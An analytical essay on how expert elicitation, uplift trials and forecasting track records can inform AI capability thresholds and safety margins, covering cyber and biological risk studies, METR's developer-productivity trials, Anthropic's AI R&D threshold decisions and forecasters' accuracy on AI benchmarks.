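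The split between the groups strongly affects where a developer would set a threshold. Suppose it decides that a 50% chance of success is too high. Interpolating between Group A's averages puts the threshold at puzzles that take the fastest humans a little over three hours. Group B's estimates never reach 50%, so they imply that no result on these five puzzles would justify the stronger safeguards. Averaging the groups would give a threshold somewhere in between, but would not settle whether the puzzles measure anything useful to a criminal.

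Murray and colleagues similarly recommend tests closer to real attacks, including uplift studies, over more puzzles of the same kind. Some of the disagreement could also have come from unclear details in the question. Participants asked how well the company defended itself, how much time the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Some also felt pushed to raise their estimates at each step because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Presenting the puzzles in random order would have been a simple way to test this.

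### Nine cyber risk models and one human panel

In December 2025 SaferAI published a much larger application, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. A human panel estimated uplift for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses by groups in the middle of a five-level scale of attackers. Language models produced the estimates for the other eight, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

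SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the human panel, and nine accepted. They answered in two rounds over weeks or months, with an online workshop in between. The model has ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so Murray and colleagues put the number of estimates at 50 per expert in each round, each with a range and reasons. For nine experts, that makes 450 estimates a round for a single scenario, though the actual number may have been lower because the study skipped factors whose probability was already at least 85% without AI.

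The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that the reason may be partly arithmetical, since a 50% chance of success can at most double while the number of attackers could rise tenfold. The factors are multiplied together to estimate total damage, so a tenfold disagreement about the number of attackers still produces a tenfold disagreement about the total.

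Two answers looked like mistakes. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the value without AI, which the expert had apparently ignored. Another expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks, which could be sincere if the expert thought AI made no difference beyond the easiest task. A facilitator could have asked. In a panel of nine with equal weights, one unnoticed mistake affects a ninth of the combined distribution.

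Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. For each expert, they calculated a rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges and others hardly did. These correlations don't measure calibration, because an expert with a narrow range far from the average may be the only one who is right. Only seed questions or later events could show whether that is so.

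To combine the answers, a program repeatedly picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions, which keeps each expert's views together. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors, which multiplies the damage by 16, and another thinks it changes nothing. Picking whole experts gives results of 1 and 16 equally often, with a mean of 8.5. If the program picked an expert separately for each factor, the mean would be only 5.1, and a result of 16 would come up once in 16 runs. The first method is better for a safety margin because the experts' disagreements don't cancel out.

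In the human panel's distribution for total damage, more than three-quarters of the simulated results are below the average, because a minority of very high results pulls it up, as at the invented earthquake site. A SSHAC panel would ask which answers produced those high results.

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model and that defenders don't improve their defences in response, so their damage estimates are too high if either assumption is wrong. But the method covers only familiar kinds of attack, and the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average values. Murray and colleagues accept that these limits probably lead them to underestimate risk where rare attacks cause most of the damage. The estimates also depended on the benchmark. They rose more steeply for factors tied to BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities, than for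 those tied to Cybench, perhaps because BountyBench's tasks are more relevant or because the five chosen span a wider range of difficulty.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. That seems right, especially for the eight scenarios without a human panel. The ransomware panel is still a useful example of what an elicited threshold would involve, because it produced a distribution of yearly damage for each level of benchmark performance. But it lacks evidence that its nine members are good at this kind of estimate.

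### The biological risk study

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the final harm directly instead of splitting it into factors. Its study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. Twenty-seven of the experts claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it under thirteen scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026.

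The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Some other AI abilities raised the estimate by about as much, and the generalists gave similar answers. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the minimum counted, an increase of 1.2 percentage points means 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

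The increase isn't purely an estimate of uplift. A forecaster told to assume that AI will pass the test by early 2026 also learns that AI is advancing quickly, and may raise her estimate because of other abilities that such progress would probably bring. This hardly matters for a capability threshold, since a test can be a good warning sign without measuring the cause of the danger. But removing this one ability from a model would not necessarily bring the risk back to 0.3%.

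The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Part of the institute's summary also includes among these safeguards a requirement to keep the most advanced models' weights private.

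Together, the two measures would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. A developer can't claim all of that reduction in its own safety margin, because it controls only one of the measures. It could count order screening only in countries that require it, but the experts assumed that screening would be required across the major economies.

Most experts expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the median participant didn't expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a top team in April 2025. Another ability in the survey, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats, had probably arrived too.

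Experts gave the 1.5% figure when they thought the test was years out of reach, so it may not be their median forecast for 2028 now that a model has passed. An expert who learns of the result might decide that the test is easier, or less relevant to real attacks, than she had thought.

### What a later panel said

A second survey suggests that many forecasters reacted in this way. In August 2025 the nonprofit Active Site approached the institute about a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the resulting survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' estimate before anyone took account of the o3 result.

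The comparison is rough because different people answered, and the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. But the broader definition should have raised the estimate, so it can't explain why the median stayed so far below 1.5%. A developer that ties a threshold to a test should ask its experts again once a model passes, before applying or dismissing the old estimate.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered a second survey after learning that the trial had found no significant uplift from the models of mid-2025. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it alone and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents also said what they would think if a repeat of the trial with newer models gave different results:

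| Novices with AI who complete all the core laboratory tasks | Median risk of a large outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A regulator could use these answers to set a capability threshold. If it accepted a yearly risk of at most 0.5%, interpolating between the first two rows would put the harmful level at a success rate of 15%. In the actual trial, 5.2% of novices with AI succeeded, so the safety margin would have to fit between 5.2% and 15%.

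Respondents disagreed much more than the medians suggest. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. For the higher group, the risk already exceeds the 0.5% limit without any improvement in AI. For someone at 0.005%, even the increase in the last row, a little over fourfold, would raise the risk to only about 0.02%, so no result in the table would reach the limit. These experts would therefore disagree about the threshold even if they agreed about uplift.

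A regulator could avoid part of this problem by limiting the relative increase, for example by requiring stronger safeguards before AI doubles the risk. Based on the median answers, that point comes at a success rate of about 20%. But doubling a risk of 1% matters far more than doubling one of 0.005%, so the disagreement about the starting level would still affect any estimate of the safeguards' benefit.

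The range of estimates was much narrower in the second survey. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial's results and the chance to see other people's forecasts. The trial's results are a good reason to agree, but agreement that comes from seeing other forecasts may be only conformity. We can't tell from the survey how much each contributed.

### An estimate from a model of the attack

Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the biological risk study, has also estimated the risk using a simple model based on historical cases, expert elicitation and the frequency of comparable events. His paper, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, covers only epidemics caused by a terrorist acting alone. He estimates that the yearly risk of such an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex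 as influenza by ten percentage points, and if a separate study of attack planning also found a significant effect.

Righetti equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. Dividing the deaths by the added risk gives an average of about two million deaths per epidemic, and dividing the damage by the deaths gives $12 million per life. Readers who think a lone attacker would more likely cause a much smaller epidemic can change that assumption and keep the rest. They can't do this with the institute's survey, because each participant's 1.5% combines every assumption in one number.

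The sixfold increase is close to the survey's fivefold one, and experts and forecasters who reviewed Righetti's report gave similar medians, with great uncertainty. But this agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Righetti worked on both studies and they cover different events under different assumptions about AI.

### Why broad ratings can't place a threshold

A Delphi study published in 2026 collected broad ratings of AI risks from 272 experts, about thirty times as many as SaferAI's ransomware panel, but didn't tie the ratings to particular test results. A developer can't use such ratings to find the capability level at which a model becomes harmful. If most of a panel rates cyberattacks as a severe risk, the developer still can't tell whether the risk becomes severe when a model solves 40 hacking tasks or 60, and adding more experts wouldn't change that.

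Broad ratings could help a regulator decide which risks deserve a more detailed study. To set a threshold, the regulator would then have to ask experts about the same harm over the same period for at least two levels of AI ability. The ransomware panel and the outbreak survey both did this, so even their rough answers are more useful than broad ratings for setting a threshold.

### Whether biological risk depends more on experts

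*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, argues that thresholds for biological risk must rely on expert judgment more than thresholds for cyber risk do. The main reason to agree is that cyber risk has a fuller record. Cyberattacks happen every day, and Murray and colleagues mention a study by other researchers that draws on more than 12,000 incidents involving AI. They also note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, that is strong evidence against the model.

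Large human-caused epidemics are too rare for such a check. The chance of going 50 years without one is 86% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 47% if it is 1.5%. Fifty years of observation would barely distinguish between these figures, which are the biological risk study's two estimates for a world with and without the more capable AI.

The contrast is weaker for the individual factors. Cyber records are numerous but very incomplete, since attackers rarely report their failures and companies often hide successful attacks. The records also can't show what a future model will add, and nobody can run a realistic experiment in which a state attacks a power grid with and without AI. But in biology, researchers can directly test whether novices do better at harmless laboratory tasks with AI, as Active Site did.

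So the argument holds for how often a catastrophe will happen, but not for every step leading to one. Researchers can check a cyber panel's estimate of next year's ransomware attacks on small businesses against the count a year later, but the panel's estimate for an attack on the power grid is about as hard to check as a biologist's estimate for an epidemic.

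## How estimates of uplift compare with experiments

A randomised trial is the best available check on an estimate of uplift, because it measures how well people do both with an AI system and without one. The organisers randomly assign participants to the two groups, which should then be alike on average. If one group does much better, the AI is probably the reason. Records of real use can't show whether a novice who succeeded with a chatbot's help would have managed with a search engine.

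A trial can check only part of a risk estimate. It mainly informs one of the four factors in SaferAI's cyber models, the chance of success. Even for that factor, researchers have to use harmless tasks, and they often supply equipment that a real attacker would have to obtain. A trial can't show how many people would attempt an attack or what the next model will add.

Two published trials can be compared directly with expert judgment because researchers collected forecasts before anyone knew the results. One tested experienced programmers and the other tested novices in a biology laboratory.

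### Programmers who thought AI was helping

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, ran the programming trial in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Programmers first described each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't make them look more productive just by producing longer code.

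Becker and colleagues also gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists a detailed description of the trial and offered them small payments for accurate predictions. The last column applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI:

| | Change in time when AI is allowed | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning specialists' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
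| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

All three groups expected AI to save time, but work took longer with it. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been small, though even a 2% slowdown is far from the savings they forecast.

The programmers' second estimate is the most worrying for anyone who relies on users' own reports, because they had just done the work and still believed that AI had saved them time. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI affected the time tasks took.

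The outside experts gave only single figures, so we can't tell whether they were overconfident as well as wrong. An expert who expected a 38% time saving might still have given a 19% slowdown a reasonable chance. A panel under Cooke's rules would have had to state quantiles, which the trial would also have tested.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from their trial. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers knew them so well that AI had less to add than it would for a beginner. The outside experts knew about this setting when they made their forecasts, so it doesn't excuse their error, but it does mean the trial can't show how much AI helps an inexperienced criminal write malware.

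### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

The slowdown result applied to early-2025 tools and was soon out of date. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, wrote that it would be a mistake to still cite it three months later. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the newcomers, the estimate is 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

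METR considers these figures unreliable. More programmers than before refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and struggled to say how long each task had taken.

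The missing people and tasks were probably those where AI helped most, so METR thinks the true saving was likely larger than its estimates. The economists' forecast of a 39% saving was badly wrong in early 2025, but the later data don't rule out a saving that large for some programmers by the end of the year. Other uplift studies could have the same problem, since people become less willing to work without AI as the tools improve.

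### Novices in a biology laboratory

The second trial is closer to the risks that thresholds are meant to cover. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site study that Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters about. In it, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that stand in for the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

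Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%). People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is no evidence of uplift, but it's also weak evidence against it, because nine successes are too few to distinguish a large drop from a large gain.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results for all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% chance of any benefit. People with AI also got further through most of the intermediate steps, and more of them grew cells successfully (69% compared with 55%). These results most plausibly reflect a modest benefit, although an analysis chosen after the trial deserves less trust than one fixed in advance.

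The trial may also have missed some of what the models could do. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. If the aim were to measure the models' full ability, this would be under-elicitation. But some novices outside the trial wouldn't know what to ask either, and Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

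The models' test scores had suggested much more uplift than the trial found. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. A developer that used this result to measure novice uplift would have overestimated that uplift.

### What forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

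Parry and colleagues collected forecasts from 77 people before the results were available. Hong and colleagues had made their own assumptions when deciding how many participants to recruit, partly by consulting experts. The two right-hand columns give the uplift that each pair of success rates implies:

| | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points | 2.1 |
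| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, and the virologists were furthest away, perhaps because specialists forget how hard the work is for a beginner. But the virologists expected the smallest relative uplift, and their ratio of 1.3 is close to the 1.4 per task that Hong and colleagues estimated afterwards. So which group looks more accurate depends partly on whether a threshold refers to novices' success rate or to their improvement. There were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

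The planners' overestimate of the success rate without AI was itself a poor expert judgment, and it also made the trial less able to check the experts' judgments about uplift. About 75 people per group would have been plenty to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. But Hong and colleagues had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at the actual success rate without AI. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance would have required about 300 people per group.

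Parry and colleagues also scored the forecasters' quantiles on 12 questions about the trial and picked out the 15 most accurate people: ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all the forecasters. The middle half of their estimates still ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%, so selecting the people who best forecast the trial did little to settle the disagreement about the probability of an outbreak.

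After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Three-quarters of them put the 2026 figure at 7.5% or less. They may have overcorrected for their earlier overestimates of uplift, since a small trial of mid-2025 models is weak evidence about models available a year later.

### Asking a developer's own staff

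AI developers also have to judge uplift among their own staff. Anthropic has a capability threshold for AI research because a model that greatly speeds up the development of its successors would leave less time to prepare safeguards. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests for this ability had become too easy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace its researchers.

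METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several problems with this survey. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the published result would have looked the same even if all 16 people had thought the chance was 49%. METR recommended adding an option for below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

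The wording and the follow-up also favoured a reassuring answer. The survey's title mentioned the threshold, and Anthropic told staff in the opening sentence that their answers were a main input to the decision. A heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five people initially gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it had only summaries of them.

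The respondents worked for the company that surveyed them, and it would face stricter requirements if the model crossed the threshold. They may still have been honest and right. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and several months of public use. A SSHAC review panel would require a documented basis even for a correct conclusion, and METR similarly judged the survey inadequate.

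### When staff report large gains

Staff also report gains that look too large. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it cited a Slack poll of about 130 employees that put their productivity with the model at roughly four times the usual level. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that their work actually sped up fourfold. It also estimates that a speedup that large would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast, since research depends on more than how quickly people work.

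Survey estimates of uplift depend partly on whether the question asks about speed or value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For example, AI might let a researcher build a data display in an hour instead of a week, but she would never have spent a week on it. METR advises AI companies to ask about value, and to ask managers or productivity researchers. It could check public work by two of the seven people who claimed the most extreme gains, and was confident that both had overstated them.

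METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have been better calibrated because they knew about the programming trial, or they may have relied too heavily on an outdated result.

### What now decides Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's later decisions rely less on staff surveys. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, bases the determination on internal measures that showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and on consistent findings from external testing. The main measure is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, and Anthropic compares how fast it rises now with how fast it rose before.

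After examining this evidence at Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Staff using the newest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave those estimates very little weight because staff had put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into company-wide progress.

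The index is better evidence than a poll, but unlike a trial, it has no control group. METR therefore had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused, and tentatively put the share at about 80%. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this by arguing that the details could help other companies go faster. That may be true, but outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

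The next system card, for Mythos 5.2, came within days. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes its estimate of the acceleration as 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. Anthropic still said it believed the model did not double the pace of its research. If we treat the refits as a rough probability distribution, there was about a one-in-three chance that progress had already doubled. A developer that would accept only a 5% chance of doubling would have acted earlier.

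A day after the release, Anthropic said in an updated filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. The rule applies when the company can "observe or expect" the specified acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Most of the evidence now comes from benchmark trends and outside testing, but the final decision depended on a forecast by the company's own staff.

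Some outsiders had erred in the opposite direction from the staff polls, expecting too little acceleration. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

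### Allowing for these errors in a margin

If a developer adjusts expert estimates of uplift in light of the trials, it is safer to widen the distribution than to shift it. Reducing every estimate would have improved accuracy for programmers in early 2025 and for novices in the laboratory, but it would have made the forecasts of AI research speed, which were already too low, even less accurate.

The trials give a rough idea of how much wider. In the programming trial, the measured time was about 1.9 times what the economists and machine-learning specialists had forecast. An error of that size was the 95% value in the earlier example of combining growth with under-elicitation. In the laboratory trial, the median forecast for people with AI was about five times their actual success rate. The trials measured different quantities and are far too few to set a general rule, but they suggest that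 errors of a factor of two should be considered ordinary.

Sampling error alone can account for most of a margin. The regulator that put the harmful level at a 15% success rate had a margin of almost ten percentage points over the trial's observed rate of 5.2%. But only four of 77 people succeeded, so a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 13%, and the margin could be as small as two points. The upper end is still below 15%, as Raman and colleagues' stricter test requires, but a two-point margin leaves little room for better models or more skilled users.

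The result was also almost six months old when it appeared, since the last laboratory session took place on 22 August 2025 and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. That is a full reporting cycle under the European Code, and companies had released newer models in the meantime. A developer could use such a trial as the starting point and ask its panel only how much the newer models would change the result. If the panel also gave quantiles for the next trial's result before that trial began, the developer would learn how much uplift had changed and how well its experts had predicted the change.

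## What experts have forecast about capability growth, and what happened

Forecasts of capability growth are easier to check than forecasts of uplift, because developers release new models every few months and their test scores can be compared with the forecasts. Several groups have collected such forecasts since 2022, and many of the outcomes are now known. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. A safety margin based on their forecasts might still have held, because the margin depends on the upper end of a forecast, while most published comparisons test the middle.

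### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and some looked as far ahead as 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of them had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve on four tests:

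| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because better language models contributed to all of them, so it is fairer to count them as a single surprise. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 3 in 100,000. Even without independence, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%.

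The experts' forecasts were good enough for setting a margin. If we read each percentage as the chance of a result at least that good, a margin set at the experts' 95% quantile would have covered all four results. The superforecasters' 95% quantile would have covered three and missed the olympiad. At the 90% quantile, the experts would have missed one result and the superforecasters three.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. A rule that shifted all their forecasts toward faster progress would therefore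 have made some of them less accurate.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risks by 2100, which weakens the hope that seed questions will identify the best long-range forecasters.

### A standing panel

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has answered regular surveys since mid-2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and for many quantities they gave 25%, 50% and 75%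 quantiles. Those quantiles describe the middle half of an expert's distribution, so a developer would have to guess the 95% value needed to set a margin.

AI progress outpaced several of the panel's median forecasts within months. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

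A reader of that article pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. A score of 14% means about two solved problems and 33% means five, so the median expert was wrong by three problems. With five successes in 15 attempts, a standard 95% interval for the model's underlying success rate runs from 12% to 62%, so luck could explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, scored its forecasts and his own in October 2026. His *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%.

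The panel's forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was also too low. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, but Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. He also reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems that month, although mathematicians may need years to validate the result. The median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027.

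In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That passed the public's median and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

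Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December is one doubling about every seven months. The median expert also expected models to reach 8 hours only in 2030. The two medians imply that after 2026 the time horizon would double about once every three years. Todd forecast 6 hours for the end of 2026, or a doubling roughly every four months, and by October he thought his forecast was on track.

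Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert on the panel gives a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would say so could have given the same answer, so a developer setting a safety margin shouldn't use the 23% as the probability of rapid progress. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its report after readers objected.

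The survey of May and June 2026 covered harm rather than capability. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert forecast was $31 billion if AI progress through 2030 is rapid and $25 billion if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. For 2031, the median forecasts were $70 billion and $46 billion, respectively. Nobody has scored these forecasts yet. The 2026 total will be a weak test because it will arrive years before anyone knows how fast AI progressed through 2030.

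### A survey that asked for ranges

The best evidence on the width of forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 respondents forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and they could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The respondents were self-selected, mostly followers of AI Digest and its staff. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

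In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compares the forecasters' answers with the results. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research tasks, scored so that an expert's reference solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified tests software repairs, and OSWorld tests ordinary computer use.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
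|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

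Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued for fast progress on the grounds that companies train their models specifically to do well on it, and others on the grounds that scores rise quickly once they pass the halfway point. Epoch AI finds these arguments reasonable and can't fully explain why they failed. Some of the most accurate forecasters also overshot. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that one of its staff came tenth out of 413 overall but did worst on this question, while two colleagues overestimated progress on RE-Bench. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of that scenario's speed.

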